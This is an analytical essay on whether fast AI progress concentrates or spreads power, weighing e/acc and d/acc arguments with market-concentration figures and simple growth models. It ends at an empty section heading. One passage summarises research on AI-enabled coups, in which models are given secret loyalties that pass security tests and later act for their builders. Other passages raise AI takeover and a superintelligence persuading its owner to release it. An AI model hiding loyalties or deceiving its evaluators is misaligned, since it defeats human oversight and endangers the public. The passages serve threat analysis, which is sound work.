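# Does accelerating AI concentrate power or spread it? The debate between e/acc and d/acc

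## The two movements and what concentrated power means

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement, founded in 2022, whose supporters want technology, especially artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as possible with little central control. Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is a rival programme from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Buterin also wants fast progress, but he would favour technologies that protect people and spread power over those that endanger people or concentrate power. Both sides say they want to prevent a few companies or officials from running the world, but they disagree about what would lead to that. E/acc supporters see central control as the danger and competition as the way to prevent it. Buterin thinks that speed alone may allow whoever is strongest to take control, so the choice of technology matters as well as the pace.

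### Where e/acc and d/acc came from

In May 2022, a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism" to a mixed reception. He has since admitted that the post was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord gave the movement a theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which argues from the thermodynamics of living things to a preference for markets over top-down control. In December 2023, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and the founder of the AI hardware startup Extropic (Fortune, 2023).

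By then a similar view had reached a much larger audience through the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023, Andreessen (2023) declared "We believe in accelerationism" and asserted that markets prevent monopolies and cartels. He closed with a list of "patron saints" that began with the Twitter handles of Beff Jezos and bayeslord.

Buterin replied six weeks later, on 27 November. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed with much of the manifesto but argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and called his alternative d/acc. Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, put the essay at 10,000 words and noted that it was more cautious than Andreessen's about AI in particular. It won praise both from people eager to speed AI up and from people worried about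 it, which the interviewer Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours called a very rare accomplishment. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) says the "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive, where "differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. The argument continues, and in March 2026 Buterin and Verdon debated each other on an a16z crypto podcast, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*.

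Both movements also define themselves against a third group, people who want AI slowed down or tightly controlled for safety. This group became prominent in 2023. In an open letter that March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked laboratories to pause development of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. In May, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety warning of a risk of extinction from AI.

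The e/acc founders chose this opponent from the start. The New Atlantis points out that even the name "e/acc" is a jab at effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good, many of whose members worry about AI. In a March 2023 conversation with Andreessen, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff Jezos recalled that the founders had bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety. They call people who would slow things down "decels". Still, both founders have said repeatedly that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare.

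Buterin's relation to the safety camp is more mixed. He rejects two of its possible strategies, central control and a general slowdown, but says the most compelling argument against his first essay came from AI safety people. Central control concentrates power by design, while a slowdown doesn't have to, although somebody would need to enforce it.

### Models, compute and self-improvement

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer adjusts by training the model on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

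Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run them and modify them, although the developer may keep the training data and code secret. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or a licensed host. The owner of a closed model therefore has power over customers, and can raise the price, watch what they do with the model or cut them off. A developer who has published a model's weights has no such power over people who run their own copies.

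Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run models. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of roughly three each year. Together, these trends increase what the paper calls effective training compute more than tenfold a year.

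Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, so that each advance helps produce the next. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a case for expecting something like this. The world's total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year because it depends on human researchers, while the cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. This hardly matters while the AI contribution is small, but once it rivals the human one, total research effort starts to grow at close to the AI rate. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress could then fit into a decade. Among the dangers of such a period, it lists takeover by AI systems and, separately, takeover by the humans who control them. Making AI obedient would address only takeover by AI systems, and might make takeover by humans easier.

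### Market share, access and political power

People in this debate often use "concentration of power" to mean several things without distinguishing them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, groups power centralisation and the unfair distribution of benefits under a single heading. Under it, one respondent cites the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 stock index. Another worries that poorer countries lack the AI resources of richer ones. Both may be right, but stock market weight and access to AI are different quantities, and a policy could improve one without changing the other.

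Three kinds of concentration need separate treatment:

- Market share: a few firms make most of the sales.
- Access to capability: a few actors can build or use the strongest models, whether or not they sell anything.
- Political or coercive power: a few actors can make others comply, through law, surveillance or force, and the others cannot easily remove them.

Some papers divide power more finely. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) distinguishes economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. It finds that AI's own influence has so far been most visible in the epistemic and narrative forms, which concern what people know and the stories they hear. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates corporate concentration, which is based on data, compute and cloud services, from state concentration, which grows through surveillance and automated government.

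One kind of power can be widely spread while another is concentrated. Suppose a hundred firms sell AI assistants to lawyers, each with 1% of the market, so a lawyer has plenty of sellers to choose from. Fifty of the firms rent their underlying model from company A and the other fifty from company B. If company A withdraws its model or changes the terms, half the market has to accept this or find another supplier that same week. Market share in legal assistants is widely spread, but two companies control access to the underlying capability.

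Coercive power can also become more concentrated when everyone has access to the same AI. A police force might download an open-weight model, which anyone else can also download, and use it to read every message in the country. This would concentrate power because only the police have the messages and the authority to act on them.

One kind of concentration can also turn into another. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, draws on two arguments about how this happens. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large state can steer trade towards smaller partners and then exploit their resulting dependence. Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that a firm which dominates its market has both the money and the motive to seek political influence, so economic and political concentration reinforce each other. Both describe a tendency that could work quickly or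 slowly, and that a court, an election or a new competitor could interrupt.

### The Herfindahl index

Economists have a standard measure for market share, the Herfindahl index (in full the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI). It is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares in percent, the index runs from near 0, for a market of very many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. In the legal assistant example, each of the hundred sellers contributes 1² = 1, so the index for assistants is 100. For the models they run on, it is 50² + 50² = 5,000. An analyst could truthfully report either figure as the concentration of "legal AI".

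The same thing happens with real data. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the index for language model services at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026. Most of the fall came from OpenAI, whose share dropped from 65% to 34%. Its 65% share alone had contributed 4,225 points (65 squared) to the 2023 index. The Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. This is decent evidence that competition has eroded one firm's dominance of one market, although the four largest firms together still held 81% of it.

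The paper calls the 2026 market, which scores 2,086 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, "moderately concentrated", but that label relies on an outdated threshold. The 2010 US merger guidelines classed a market as highly concentrated above 2,500. As *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) explains, the antitrust agencies lowered that threshold to 1,800 in December 2023, so the market is highly concentrated by the current standard.

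*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gets a much lower figure by counting business relationships between companies instead of market strength. It reports the inverse of the index, which can be read as the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same concentration. For AI models this is about 27.6 firms, which corresponds to an index of roughly 360. The 2,086 for model services corresponds to fewer than five. The researchers expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. Results also vary by use. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) finds that a small number of commercial providers dominate translation, programming, legal and health-related tasks, while other categories are less concentrated.

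Better data would narrow these differences, but no version of the index measures political power. The index adds up sales, so it leaves out the AI that a ministry uses to govern or an army uses to fight, and the strongest model that a developer keeps for its own research. It also leaves out a government's ability to stop other people's sales. *Artificial Intelligence* makes this point about the raw materials at the start of the AI supply chain, where a country with a near-monopoly over refining exercises power through an export licence rather than a price.

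### Three questions for any case

Since no single number will do, a claim that some technology or policy concentrates power has to survive three plainer questions:

1. How many actors hold the capability?
2. How far behind are the rest?
3. Who can check or replace the holders?

The number of holders depends on what "holding" means. A closed model may have millions of users but only one holder, because a single company can end everyone's access. The potential holders of an open-weight model are the people with enough compute to run it. For a very large model, there may be far fewer of them than people who can download the file.

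The lag between the leading developer and the rest is usually given in months, but how much a month matters depends on how fast AI is progressing and what it is used for. If effective training compute grows tenfold a year, a developer six months behind on the same path has about a third as much as the leader. That gap may be trivial for translating a contract but could be decisive for defending a computer network against an attacker with a newer model. Under recursive self-improvement, the leader's advantage might widen by itself, though whether it would is one of the main uncertainties in the debate.

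Checks on those who hold power matter even when several people or companies hold it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that concentrated power does the most harm when the people it affects cannot understand a decision, negotiate terms, change providers or get a review. Having another product on the market does not guarantee that people can do any of these things. Spreading a capability widely, however, may make it harder to monitor or govern. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentration nor diffusion is "automatically safe", and that the outcome depends on accountability and institutional constraints.

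Formal checks can also differ from real ones. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, the formal check on the company's leadership, used its legal authority to try to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The attempt collapsed after employees threatened to quit en masse, so in practice the staff acted as a check on the board. In a passage that Roberts quotes, Buterin complained that OpenAI's arrangement had given power to five unaccountable people who acted on secret information.

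## The accelerationist argument that speed spreads power

Accelerationists expect rivals, more than boards or regulators, to keep a powerful AI developer in check. They make this argument in the 2022 notes by Beff Jezos and bayeslord, two essays that Andreessen published in 2023, and interviews that Verdon has given up to July 2026. These sources contain a theory about energy and intelligence and four claims about power. The claims depend on different premises, so one could be true and another false.

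### Energy, intelligence and variety

The 2022 notes begin with "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more free energy (energy that can do work). On this view, life is one such form, and intelligence helps it find resources. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for those resources, and capitalism steers resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation. Beff Jezos and bayeslord conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence and that people should help the process along.

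Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, a logarithmic measure of how much energy a civilisation captures and uses. In an episode of the podcast Manifold published in July 2026, he told the physicist Steve Hsu that he wants civilisation to capture and use more energy and to get more intelligence from each watt.

This implies nothing about how power is distributed. A civilisation's total energy use is the same whether a million firms consume the energy or one does, and a dictatorship that built enough solar panels would rank above a free society that built fewer. A physical tendency also doesn't give anyone a reason to want its result. Parts of the theory suggest that power will concentrate. Beff Jezos and bayeslord expect smarter meta-organisms to have an advantage in finding resources, and Verdon told Hsu that systems secure resources in order to get better at securing more. An organisation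 that did this well would gain a growing lead over others.

The case for spreading power comes from a separate idea, variety. Beff Jezos and bayeslord cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. They infer that an economy with many different approaches adapts faster than one under central control.

A simple version of the theorem works for companies. Let pᵢ be company i's share of a market, fᵢ its growth rate (which stays fixed) and f̄ the average growth rate, weighted by share. Companies that grow faster than average gain share:

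dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

It follows that the average growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance:

df̄/dt = Σ pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)²

So variety speeds up improvement, but the same equations imply that the fastest grower takes over. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one grows at 20% a year and the other at 10%, compounding continuously. The faster one has about 73% of the market after ten years and 95% after thirty. By year thirty, the variance in growth rates has fallen by more than four-fifths, and improvement has slowed in proportion. Competition reduces variety unless new companies keep arriving with new approaches. Fisher's theorem is a reason to want many competitors, but it doesn't show that there will be many.

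The founders also distrust central control because they think it works badly. They argue that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, that regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system, and that anyone who corrupts the top of the hierarchy controls all of it. In the manifesto, Andreessen gives the economist Friedrich Hayek's version of this argument, which is that the people closest to the buyer know things no planner can.

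This part of the theory concerns power, but it is an argument against giant companies as well as governments, since a few people at the top run a company too. Verdon accepts this. He told Hsu that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is probably a good person, but that someone worse could take over the company and its powerful AI. Verdon used to favour pure decentralisation but now wants a balance, in which a central body might set one broad variable, much as the US Federal Reserve does, and leave the rest to companies.

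### Whether competition erodes a lead

Andreessen believes markets prevent monopolies because a seller who neglects customers loses them, and must then improve or leave the market. Verdon's version borrows a distinction from computer science between exploring new options and exploiting known ones. He told Hsu that companies that only exploit what they have are stable for a while but then decay, and companies that explore overtake them. He thinks Elon Musk's AI business, which he considers behind on algorithms, will catch up if it has enough computing power, and he wants Musk to have competitors as well. In July 2026 the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, also argued for competition over consolidation. *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing, and the Future* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discusses routing, where a customer sends different tasks to different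 models. A customer who does this can drop a supplier fairly easily.

Competition works this way only if followers can close the gap faster than the leader can extend it. OpenAI's loss of market share since 2023 fits the claim, although a company can lose customers while its best model stays ahead. One good year for the leader would be very weak evidence against the claim. Stronger evidence would be a capability gap that widened over several generations of models even though the followers had plenty of money and talent. A steady fall in the number of developers able to train a frontier model would also count against it.

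### Whether cheap AI strengthens individuals

Andreessen's earlier essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm a16z published in June 2023, addresses the worry that the owners of AI will reap all the rewards. He replies that an owner makes the most money by selling to as many people as possible. His example is Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and used the proceeds to develop cheaper models. In the manifesto, Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it creates.

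This argument is about wealth and only partly applies to power. If AI created $10 trillion of value a year and five companies kept 2%, they would share $200 billion. Their customers would be much richer but might still depend on those companies for nearly everything they did.

Verdon told Hsu that the "greatest danger" is a huge gap in AI capability, because a company or country with much stronger AI could predict how others would behave and so control them. His remedy is to spread AI as widely as possible, and he sees open source as a good though imperfect way to do it. He also wants the US First Amendment's protection of free speech extended to "synthetic speech", and an equivalent of the Second Amendment's right to bear arms for compute. The second idea goes back at least to a December 2024 interview, Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). He doesn't think everyone needs a supercomputer in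 the basement, but he wants people to own a personal AI that learns from them, so that no committee can quietly change what it tells them.

Andreessen's reasoning holds only if developers gain more from selling their best models than from keeping them. Tesla gains more from selling its cars because it has little use for a million of them. But an AI developer could put a million copies of its best model to work on research. If that paid better than selling access, the developer would have a profit motive to hold the model back.

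Verdon's remedy has a different weakness, which is that institutions may gain more from the same AI than individuals do, like the police force with everyone's messages. If large organisations consistently get more out of openly available models because they have more data, money or legal authority, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

### Whether safety controls lead to tyranny

Opposition to control was part of e/acc from the beginning. In the conversation transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Beff Jezos described the founders' opponents as people who "seek to control our lives". Hsu put the argument to Verdon as a chain of steps:

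1. Preventing dangerous AI means stopping everyone from building it, because a country left out of the ban (his example is Singapore) would win.
2. Only a world government could do that.
3. The world government would control the laboratories and decide which AI systems they could build.
4. Whoever ran it could control the rest of humanity.

Verdon agreed, and added that power of this kind attracts people who want it for themselves. He thinks a government with the only advanced AI could also use it to engineer public consent, so that democracy would survive in name only.

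Andreessen had made a similar point about enforcement in the a16z essay. Plutonium is hard to get, but AI is "math and code", so suppressing it would require a government to monitor every computer. He also expects restrictions to grow. He argues that social media rules against things nearly everyone condemns led to demands for more and more censorship, and that AI may become the "control layer for everything in the world". He also warns that established companies hide behind sincere safety campaigners to obtain rules that shut out competitors. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking reform of 2010. The biggest banks grew larger after it passed, though that alone doesn't show that the law made them grow.

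Hsu's argument holds only if partial control is useless. A country could require its largest developers to test their models for dangerous abilities without a world government. Such a law wouldn't stop a determined foreign state, but it might prevent an accident at one of those developers. Training a frontier model also takes far more hardware than the phrase "math and code" implies, so it is easier to detect than a program running on a laptop. Verdon himself accepts that some regulation may eventually make sense, although he thinks none is best for now.

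The larger claim, that safety controls are the *main* route to tyranny, also has to be compared with other routes, since a company or an army might gain coercive power without any safety law. The claim would look weak if safety rules operated for years without spreading beyond their original purpose or driving out small developers, and weaker still if someone achieved domination under light regulation. Accelerationists would have strong evidence if a government used its safety powers to punish critics or favour a friendly company.

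### Whether slowing down protects the leaders or helps China

One of the accelerationists' two predictions about a slowdown is that it would freeze today's leaders in place. Verdon told Hsu that suppressing variety would "crystallize the current system". Whether a slowdown would keep the leaders ahead depends on the rule that imposes it. If one developer is six months ahead and a government forbids anyone to go beyond that developer's present level for a year, the follower catches up halfway through. If the government instead requires a licence that only established companies can afford, the follower may never catch up. The prediction fails if the lag between leaders and followers shrinks during an actual slowdown.

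The other prediction is that a slowdown would let a less free country take the lead. In the a16z essay, Andreessen calls Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI because, he says, the Communist Party views the technology as a means of controlling the population. He still puts much of the blame for slow progress on government. Andreessen and Girishankar (2026) discuss competition with China alongside regulatory and policy barriers. Verdon believes that China would secretly break an agreement to pause because it would have too much to gain by continuing. The prediction holds only if China is close enough to take the lead and can continue without others noticing. A reliable way to inspect data centres would undermine it, as would a long chip shortage in China.

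This last argument is hard to reconcile with the other three because it favours a lead for one side. Andreessen wants the West to win "global AI technological superiority", and Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, quotes a stronger phrase from his closing plan, "absolute global dominance". Verdon told Hsu that the most stable arrangement is a rough balance in which nobody far outmatches anyone else, and his warning about gaps in capability applies to countries as well as companies. Someone can consistently want competition at home and dominance abroad only if they trust the dominant country's own institutions to restrain it.

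### Economies of scale

The most serious objection to this argument is that some markets concentrate without help from regulators. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and serving a customer costs $10 a year. A developer with 100 million customers has an average annual cost of $20 per customer, while a rival with 10 million has an average cost of $110. If both charge $30, the larger developer makes $1 billion, which is enough to train another model, and the smaller one loses $800 million. The smaller company will probably leave the market or sell itself to a larger one, even though nobody has behaved badly or captured a regulator.

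In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) accuse e/acc of "blind faith in markets". They argue that a few companies in rich countries already capture the value from AI supply chains, and that AI with general human-level ability could centralise geopolitical power further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a more extreme case in an interview with Rodriguez. If one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, he says, about ten minds "get to decide almost everything". Ordinary competition would not prevent this, because five companies can compete hard on price and still leave the important decisions to a handful of AIs or executives.

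Verdon replies that an advantage from scale lasts only as long as the technology it rests on. He told Hsu that AI running on today's graphics chips will eventually level off, because people can build only so many nuclear reactors to power them, and that new kinds of computer will start the next cycle. He is building one such computer and admits that this biases him. As evidence that there is room for improvement, he points out that a human brain runs on 20 watts, orders of magnitude less than a frontier model needs. He also rejects the idea that an AI which reaches human level will improve itself overnight, since computation has physical limits. If so, a leader would have less chance to get far ahead of everyone else.

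Better chips would not necessarily close the gap, though. If chips became 10,000 times as efficient, home computers and data centres could both do 10,000 times as much with the same electricity, so the ratio between them would not change. Ordinary people would be safer only if some level of AI could protect them well enough that an opponent with stronger AI gained little advantage.

Trends in AI support both sides. The compute that developers use for frontier training runs multiplies every year, but according to O'Neill and colleagues, the size of model needed to solve a given difficult problem halves every three months. At that rate, a model can match last year's at a sixteenth of the size. Accelerationists are right that any particular ability soon becomes cheap, but their critics have the stronger argument about the frontier, where costs keep rising for new entrants. How much this matters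 for power depends on whether people can defend themselves with an AI that is a year old.

### Speed as a means and as an end

Some accelerationists would have to change their minds if speed turned out to concentrate power, but others would not. Verdon seems to belong to the first group when he talks about politics. He told Hsu that he would rather die than see a totalitarian world government with advanced AI. But in the same interview he called more intelligence for civilisation "the ultimate good", and someone who believed only that would not object to a single company that produced more intelligence than a thousand small ones. His theory of variety predicts that a decentralised world will also grow fastest, so he has to choose between decentralisation and growth only if that prediction is wrong.

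He is relaxed about concentrated wealth. Fortune reported that he said "I'm for billionaires" on Lex Fridman's podcast in December 2023 and compared them to "proof-of-stake voting", in which people who own more of a cryptocurrency have more influence over its network.

Others in the movement emphasize abundance more than the spread of power. In a tweet quoted in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, defined e/acc by technological optimism and the creation of "as much human abundance as possible". Andreessen is somewhere in between. He lists monopolies and cartels among his enemies in his manifesto, but he measures abundance by falling prices, and prices can fall in a market that very few companies control.

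Many of the best-known advocates also stand to make money if their view prevails. Andreessen ends the a16z essay by saying that his firm is thrilled to back as many AI builders as it can. In the same essay, he tells readers to discount the warnings of people whose salaries or grants depend on fear of AI, so it is fair to apply the same test to him. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses both e/acc and effective altruism as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the technology industry's old impulses.

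Investors' financial interests don't always favour competition, either. An investor in small companies benefits from open models and light rules, which keep costs down. Once one of those companies is large, the same investor benefits from whatever keeps rivals out. Verdon praised San Francisco's startup culture to Hsu for producing rare outcomes with "huge returns", and such an outcome is often a company that dominates its market. For now a16z argues publicly for openness. In July 2026, discussing what would happen if a handful of laboratories came to dominate AI, Ben Horowitz, who co-founded the firm with Andreessen, defended open models as critical for competition (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026).

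## The d/acc argument that the kind of technology decides

Buterin accepts that a balance among many rivals has worked well in the past, but he thinks it depended on rulers needing many people to carry out their orders and on rivals being able to catch up with whoever was ahead. He thinks AI may remove both conditions. He made this case in his 2023 essay, a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours and his January 2025 follow-up. In his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*, he turned to ways of forcing companies to share what they have.

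### Ruling without many people's cooperation

Buterin explains his fear with a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even a despot cannot watch everyone, so he relies on local officials, who carry out his orders imperfectly and leave people some practical freedom. In the twentieth century modern transport made distance matter much less, which Buterin thinks partly explains the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. AI could also remove the limit on how many people a ruler can watch. OpenAI was then serving over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that similar tools would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a country. In the interview he cited Russia, where the police can let a protest go ahead, identify the participants from camera footage and knock on their doors days or months later.

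Soldiers and officials also limit a ruler because they can refuse orders. Buterin credits people who refused with preventing nuclear wars, allowing the Berlin Wall to open and saving lives during the Holocaust. A dictator with a robot army could get angry in the evening and invade a neighbour before midnight. He wouldn't need an excuse, because he wouldn't have to persuade anyone to fight. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) wrote in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that he had largely missed this point about war before reading Buterin's essay.

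Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give a fuller account of the mechanism in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize power today needs other people's help, and those people can refuse or talk. Advanced AI could replace them in three ways:

- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to the head of state.
- The leaders of an AI project build secret loyalties into their models, which pass security tests and then act for those leaders once an army has deployed them.
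- A small group has sole access to AI that is better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuading or hacking, and uses it to gain power until a coup is possible.

Competition between AI developers helps most when the danger is one group having sole access to the strongest AI, because a rival with similar AI could resist. It might help against hidden loyalties if the army buys from several suppliers and one supplier's systems can stop another's. But it does little to stop a leader, such as a president who commands the army, from using loyal AI to replace people who might refuse orders. That AI only has to be good enough to replace them, even if others have AI that is just as good. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against such uses, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several groups access to the strongest systems.

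Nielsen points out that Apple, Google and Microsoft know far more about him than the Stasi knew about East Germans, yet they don't behave like the Stasi. He finds the usual explanations, that companies have no police and that customers can leave, only partly convincing. The ability to watch people evidently isn't enough to produce tyranny, so Buterin's argument also requires AI to replace the people who enforce orders. Whether that happens depends on what armies and ministries decide to automate.

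### Why easy defence might favour freedom

Buterin wants to change the conditions that make domination easy. He argues that free societies do better where attack is hard. His main example is Switzerland, which gives much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He attributes its success to its mountains as well as good political strategy. Mountains also sheltered the stateless societies that the anthropologist James C. Scott described in Zomia, a region of upland Southeast Asia. But the Eurasian steppes had little to stop an invader, so people there had to conquer or be conquered. Buterin also draws on the historian Sarah Paine, who contrasts land powers with sea powers, which are protected by water and tend to value trade.

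These few chosen cases can't establish a general rule. Mountains also protect warlords, and a dictator who is safe from invasion may stay in office longer. A proper test would compare many places with similar wealth and history but different terrain. Still, the mechanism is plausible. In 2025 Buterin said he expects that where defence is hard, a period of war of all against all will be followed by rule by the strongest. People who cannot protect themselves will accept a protector, who may never leave. This prediction is his main reply to people who want decentralised acceleration but don't care whether technology favours defence. He thinks they may stop the would-be dictator they worry about, but have no way to change the conditions that keep producing new ones.

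Defence can also replace coercion in ordinary life. If software is secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers, and if vaccines arrive quickly, they have less reason to punish people for spreading disease. Buterin thinks this matters because decentralised groups are bad at punishment. He learned this while advising Gitcoin Grants, a programme that lets the Ethereum community direct money to projects it considers useful. After a dispute over payments to Twitter influencers, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the idea. Because groups struggle with punishment, they often leave it to a central board. Technology that makes punishment less necessary therefore removes one reason to have the board.

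Buterin's d/acc programme covers physical infrastructure, disease, computer security and misinformation. In each area, he favours tools that people can use without relying on a central authority to identify the enemy.

It is hard to sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones. Nielsen notes that many countries with nuclear weapons have called them defensive, and that a country could kill people by withholding a vaccine, though nobody would call a vaccine a weapon. He suggests that asking whose interest a technology serves is often clearer. Buterin admits that some cases will be unclear, but says the same is true of "freedom" and "equality", which people still find useful concepts. He is wary of military defence. He told 80,000 Hours that someone might start building weapons to help Ukraine and a year later find a completely different war going on in Gaza.

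### Whether many AIs can stay in balance

Buterin calls the accelerationists' world of many rival AIs "polytheistic AI". He understands its appeal but doubts that it would last. Ethereum's supporters have a similar aim, since they don't want any one program to run most of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%. Buterin credits deliberate, coordinated effort for the drop and says the market would not have produced it automatically. Nielsen also doubts that a world of many rival AIs would last, because markets for information so often end with one winner taking most of the business.

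The deeper reason for doubt is that a small lead in AI could widen, depending on how fast AI grows. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead turns into a larger one. The worst case is a sudden leap, such as an algorithm worth a hundredfold increase in compute, because whoever found it first could use it to find all the later improvements before anyone else.

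Suppose lab A starts with a capability of 1.2 and lab B with 1.0. If both grow exponentially at the same rate *g*, each lab's capability is multiplied by e^(gt) after time *t*, so A stays 1.2 times as capable as B.

Now suppose that capable AI speeds up research, so that a lab's growth is proportional to the square of its capability:

dx/dt = x²

A lab that is twice as capable then adds capability four times as fast. For a lab that starts at x₀, the solution is

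x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t)

and the ratio between the two labs is 1.2(1 − t) / (1 − 1.2t).

| Time | Lab A | Lab B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

Throughout the calculation, lab B reaches each level exactly one-sixth of a time unit after lab A. The ratio between them grows so large because lab A gets so much more done in that time. So a developer that is four months behind, just as it was a year ago, may now be in a much worse position.

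If capability triples every year, a four-month lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 3^(1/3), or about 1.4. If capability grows thirtyfold a year, the same lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 30^(1/3), or about 3.1.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. No agreed scale can show that one AI is twice as capable as another, and a lab with three times the capability wouldn't necessarily have three times the power. The squared equation also can't hold for long, because it would make lab A infinitely capable at about t = 0.83. In this model, Verdon's claim that computation has physical limits means that such growth would soon stop. The danger is that it might continue just long enough for one lab to gain a lead the others couldn't close.

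Labs also copy one another. Staff change jobs, researchers publish, and a developer can train its model on the answers of a competitor's model. To model copying, suppose lab B gains an extra amount each year equal to the gap between the labs times a copying speed *c*. Under exponential growth, copying steadily shrinks lab A's relative lead. With *c* = 1 per year, the lead falls from a factor of 1.2 to about 1.07 in the first year.

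Under the squared equation, Lab B catches up as long as *c* is larger than B's own capability, which in this equation is also its percentage growth rate. After that the lead widens again, unless AI speeds up the copying too. A leader can slow the copying by keeping its best model for internal research, since rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't use.

This makes both sides' predictions easier to test. Falling prices for last year's abilities show that copying works, but the argument depends on whether the leader's internal research is speeding up faster than the copying, and prices don't measure that.

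### Tools that keep people involved

Buterin objects even to a stable balance among superintelligent AIs, because humans might have no say in it. He compares a person giving orders to such an AI to an eight-year-old who legally owns an adult slave. The adult could probably talk the child into signing a release. He also argues that if countries or companies compete, those that let the AI decide would outperform those that insist on human control. Nielsen considers this plausible but points to chess, where people still run the world championship even though computers play far better.

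Buterin prefers AI that works as a tool, with frequent human feedback, to AI that acts alone for long periods. For example, an artist might use a program to revise a picture twenty times. Later, he would have people connect to computers more directly through brain-computer interfaces, until the superintelligence is partly human. Because these interfaces could read and write people's thoughts, he wants open-source developers to lead in building them.

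Wiblin answered that competition would push people to drop the human part, just as nobody trying to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would build the aircraft around a bird. Buterin replied that intelligence is less like flight than it seems, since much of success depends on social skill and developers already build AI from vast amounts of human writing. That may explain why humans are useful now, but competition could still remove them later, and Buterin acknowledged that he had no firm answer.

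### A ten-year delay or a monopoly

In November 2023 Buterin polled his followers on three platforms, asking whether they would rather have one group monopolize advanced AI for ten years or have everyone wait ten years for it. The monopolist was a company, a government or an international body, depending on the poll. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one.

Buterin concedes that each poll was small but thinks the uniform result is significant. Nielsen objects that there is "a big selection effect", because many of Buterin's followers are interested in alternatives to state currencies and would naturally oppose central control. Asking on three platforms doesn't remove this problem if the same kind of person follows him on each. The question also assumed that the technology was too dangerous to release freely, so an accelerationist who wanted neither future could not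 say so.

The polls are better evidence for a narrower point, that people who distrust the state don't always oppose delay. Many of them dislike monopoly more than delay. Buterin therefore suggested that a complete ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, might be more popular than licensing if governments also required developers to make all permitted models open source. Licensing lets a few companies continue, while this combination would hold every developer to the same limit and make the permitted models available to everyone.

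### Mandatory diffusion

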